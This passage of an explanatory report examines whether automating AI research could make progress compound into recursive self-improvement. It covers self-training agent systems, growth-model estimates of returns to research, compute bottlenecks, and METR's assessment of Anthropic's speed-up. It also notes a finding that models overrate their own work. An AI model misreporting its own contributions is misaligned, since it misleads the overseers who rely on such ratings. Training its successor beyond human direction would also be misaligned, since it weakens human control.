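None of these systems changes the model itself, so the model's ability limits what they can do. As a next step, Zhang and colleagues propose letting an agent rewrite its own training program, but they did not try it because of the cost.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that changes a model's weights through post-training. The system proposes changes to the training data and method, launches the runs, reads the results and decides which changes to keep. It trained a 30-billion-weight version of Nvidia's Nemotron model over four rounds and several weeks without human intervention. Most earlier public experiments of this kind used models of about 124 million weights, the size used in the NanoGPT speedrun.

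The developers also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. They had no public human result to compare with at those sizes, so they claim only that the loop ran to completion, not that its recipe was as good as an expert's.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) lets an agent revise both the training method and the software that diagnoses training problems. If the existing measurements can't explain why a run went wrong, the agent adds new ones. With a nine-billion-parameter model for software tasks, the system scored 4.39 points higher than a human-engineered reinforcement learning recipe. That recipe is a more useful baseline than an untrained model, though the margin over it is modest.

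People can also give an agent a knowledge package for this work. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote out human experience of post-training as procedures, rules and limits for the agent to follow.

Changing the weights removes one of the fixed parts, but it doesn't by itself make the process recursive. If one model repeatedly trains another, only the second improves. An improvement in one round could speed up the next only if the trained model took over the training and did it better than its predecessor.

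## Whether the gains compound

A system that trains a better model or writes a better skill does not yet satisfy step 5, because the next improvement may be as hard to find as the last. Economists who study innovation have a simple formula for when progress speeds itself up. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but few of these figures measure the quantities in the formula.

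### Level gains and growth gains

A level gain raises performance once, while a growth gain raises the rate of improvement. Suppose a team's software scores 100 and improves by 5% a month. A knowledge package that lifts the score to 120 puts the team 20% ahead of where it would have been, and a year later it is still 20% ahead (216 against 180). A rival team also starts at 100 and has no package, but it finds a better way of working, so its software improves by 6% a month. Its score is only 201 after a year, but it overtakes the first team after about 19 months and keeps pulling away.

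Most gains from skills, kernels and small training sets are level gains. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, for example, shortened later training runs without making the next saving easier to find. For gains to compound, each improvement has to raise the growth rate again. If a growth gain happened only once, the rival team would stay at 6% a month, which is not enough for step 5.

### When progress speeds itself up

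Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Their co-authors include Jack Clark and Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. It doesn't double the pace because some of the new researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With β = 0.5, the same researchers working on software that is twice as good make progress at only 71% of their earlier rate.

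While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it. If a model becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so R doubles whenever A does. Substituting a multiple of A for R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers but also makes their job harder, and the first effect is stronger when r is above 1.

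| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| All ten doublings | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |

AI does all the research in every column, so complete automation doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up. Progress continues even when r is below 1. The software in the last column still becomes 1,024 times as good, but it takes nearly twice as long as in the first.

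The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1. In the first column, the doubling times add up to no more than about 90 months however many doublings there are, so the software would become infinitely good in about seven and a half years. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

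Suppose a single knowledge package from an expert makes the software 1.5 times as good overnight. In the model, this moves the software ahead by a little over half a doubling but leaves λ and β, and so r, unchanged. Growth would then be about 4% faster than before the package in the first column and about 4% slower in the last. A package can therefore speed up later progress only if r was already above 1.

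A package would change r itself only if it changed one of the exponents, for example by helping thousands of agents avoid duplicating each other's work. Agents that revise their own instructions might find such a package, but the longest runs of the skill-revising loops mostly scored lower than the short ones.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covers three subfields of AI and gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1.

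*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, uses a similar earlier estimate of about 1.25 for software, drawn from fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the same earlier work as inconclusive but considers it plausible that returns are high enough for the gains to compound.

How quickly progress speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, not on r alone. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. *GATE* uses default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. Its r of 1.25 is not much lower, but each doubling would take 95% as long as the last. Reaching ten times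 today's pace would then take about 42 doublings, or a three-trillion-fold improvement in software, compared with about 360-fold on the other estimate. The comparison is rough because *GATE* measures effort in dollars, not researchers, but it shows how much the short timetable depends on large exponents.

The large exponents are hard to believe. With λ = 1.40, doubling the workforce would make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate one another's efforts. The estimates may be too high because, as they note, computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make r too high for a period in which AI supplies more researchers but not more chips.

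The data are also crude. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by the number of people who published in a field, and they measure software by the computing needed to train a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing a model uses once trained, which may improve at a different rate.

Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, including better scaffolds, so they ignore most of the gains the elicitation argument is about. A more capable model may also be worth more than extra copies of a weaker one, since many mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one.

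### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person eight hours. At those rates, if AI systems did all the research, they could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's models.

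Those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose every test takes 1,000 chip-hours and a company can spare a million chip-hours a month. It can then test 1,000 ideas a month, whether 1,000 researchers are proposing them or 20 million. Extra researchers would help only by choosing better ideas or designing tests that need fewer chip-hours.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the objection into the growth model. They add a quantity σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the notation used above, software progress speeds itself up without extra chips only under these conditions:

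| How well labour replaces computing | Condition |
|---|---|
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is negative |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | (1 − γ) × λ is larger than β |
| Well (σ above 1) | λ is larger than β |

Here γ is the weight of computing in research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the middle condition fails when γ exceeds one sixth. The condition for σ below 1 is almost impossible to meet, because it requires a negative β. Each discovery would then make the next one easier, and a fixed number of human researchers could set off the same explosion. But in fields from computer chips to drug development, people have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

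Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

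The main reply is that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI systems may get better at this. Some software improvements also need few or no experiments. The evidence from agents is mixed. In METR's speedrun test, most of the agents' spending went to experiments, although a better set-up could have made those cheaper. Wen and colleagues' agents found methods that worked on small models, but the one they tried on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear gain.

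The objection probably applies to some parts of AI research more than others. Timing a kernel takes seconds, so millions of extra attempts would be useful, whereas a new way of training large models may need a large test. Progress could speed up in areas where small tests are enough, then slow down as it comes to depend on large ones. Chips may not yet be the main limit on current agents, though, since the agents in Epoch's method-invention test had 3,000 GPU-hours each and still fell far short of the human method.

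Long training runs are a related obstacle. They can take three months or more, which limits developers to about four model generations a year, however fast the researchers think. Developers can get around this by repeatedly improving a finished model with fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds. Knowledge packages would matter most in that case, but it is unclear how far a company can get without a new pre-training run.

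### How much of the work AI does

The companies have published far more about how much work AI does than about r. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing.

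Code is only part of research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure the rest. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduces an index based on a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

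Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's models produced these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings, and Hong at Epoch found that models tend to overrate their own work.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, summarises the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. Based on a survey of 12 senior staff, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. People still chose the research directions,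 designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

### What a share of the work is worth in speed

If AI reduces a fraction p of the working time to nothing and the rest takes as long as before, the work goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it also limits how much one fast kernel can speed up a whole network.

| Share of working time that AI removes | Speed of the whole |
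|---|---|
| 12% | 1.14× |
| 26% | 1.35× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 95% | 20× |

If Claude's 26% were a share of working time, and that time fell to zero, Anthropic's research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed in this way would require AI to remove half of all working time.

But neither the 26% nor the 90% is a share of time. AI-led work still takes some of a person's time, because somebody has to write the request and supervise the result. Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, so the true gain could be larger than 1.35. Some of the work Claude leads would never have happened without it. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but no company would have given someone four years to do it, so the fixes didn't save four years of research.

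The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to the share of time it saves. An engineer may spend only 40% of the day writing code and the rest in discussion, planning and checking results. If AI took over 90% of the writing and using it took no time, it would remove 36% of the day's work and make the engineer about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

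The volume of code is no better a measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Infobae, the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times, but nothing else Anthropic has published suggests that its research sped up more than fivefold between the two quarters.

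In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa found that very different situations could explain the eightfold rise. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast while extra code added little, with researchers moving their time to whatever else was holding them up. Or coding might have sped up much less while extra code was very useful. The amount of code is the same either way, so it can't show how much faster the research goes. Kwa adds that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

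### Measuring the pace itself

The most direct evidence on step 5 is how fast the models improve. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, computing and headcount.

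Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

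METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

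Before METR's assessment, Anthropic's own statements had been lower. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in an August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of that report gave a central estimate of just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. After reviewing the report, METR judged it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The speed-up also surprised some outside experts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

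Staff report a much larger effect. In March 2026, the median of 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model gave an average estimate of about 12 times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making people work five times as fast would be enough. METR's result fits Redwood's guess better if staff overestimate their gains by about a factor of two. If they don't, a twelvefold gain in labour has produced less than a twofold gain in pace, and something other than labour, such as computing power, must be holding progress back.

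A doubled pace is a growth gain, and it is stronger evidence for step 5 than any of the smaller experiments, but it does not yet show that r is above 1. AI was taking over more of the work during the speed-up, which raises research effort even if the software doesn't improve. Separating the effect of automation from that of better software would require checking whether the pace keeps rising after AI's share of the work stops growing.

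The pace has also jumped before for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented, and with more reinforcement learning. METR compares the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling it found comes on top of most of that earlier jump. But the earlier jump shows that one good idea can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research.

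Google DeepMind's own index, built from 92 tests, has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

In late November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to build their successors and that this is driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The company's report used data from before October, so the situation may have changed. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made much the same claim in the week that the report found no significant speed-up, so such remarks are weak evidence without figures.

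### Clark's forecast and research taste

Clark forecasts a probability of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for an October report by the company Gladstone AI, expected full recursive self-improvement to begin much sooner, in 3 to 12 months.

Clark's reason is that engineering may be enough. He and Marina Favaro argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that major new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. Between such ideas, researchers make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that kind of work.

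The usual objection is that researchers also need taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. One AI researcher, commenting on Clark's newsletter Import AI, expects models to take over much of the work of junior researchers but not the choice of direction. He argues that, with so many possible ideas, a creative guess saves more time than fast testing, so models without creativity would give only a modest boost. Another reader thought the best researchers spend about 20% of their time carrying out ideas and 80% choosing them. If so, removing all the execution time would make them only 1.25 times as fast.

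Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's taste is improving. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. It preferred the best model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, the test shows progress between models but not whether Claude's taste is as good as a person's.

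In a reply to the first commenter, Clark agreed that evidence is thinnest for the rare insights that change a whole field, but he still expects major changes even if AI improves only at engineering. He and Favaro go further and argue that gains would compound even if Claude never developed good taste, because people would spend most of their time on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction.

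Amdahl's law supports only part of that claim. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times as fast. It could go no faster until people sped up their 5% or handed over some of it. The growth rate would jump, then start to fall as improvements became harder to find. For gains to compound without end, AI would have to keep taking over the remaining work, including the choice of what to work on. Clark's forecast therefore depends more on taste than the engineering argument suggests, unless choosing directions matters very little.

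### What the companies don't report

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed the public evidence. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no system the companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It is unclear how much AI speeds up the work. No one systematically reports how much of the work AI does, how much computing goes to experiments AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

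Chan and colleagues say that estimating r also requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI researchers. Anthropic's September measurements include the allocation of computing, but the split that Mint reports is between safety work and other research. About 6% of the computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

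METR, an outside evaluator that had access to more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, says it saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further progress. Nobody outside the two organisations can check that judgement for now. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the confidential material could have helped its competitors move faster.
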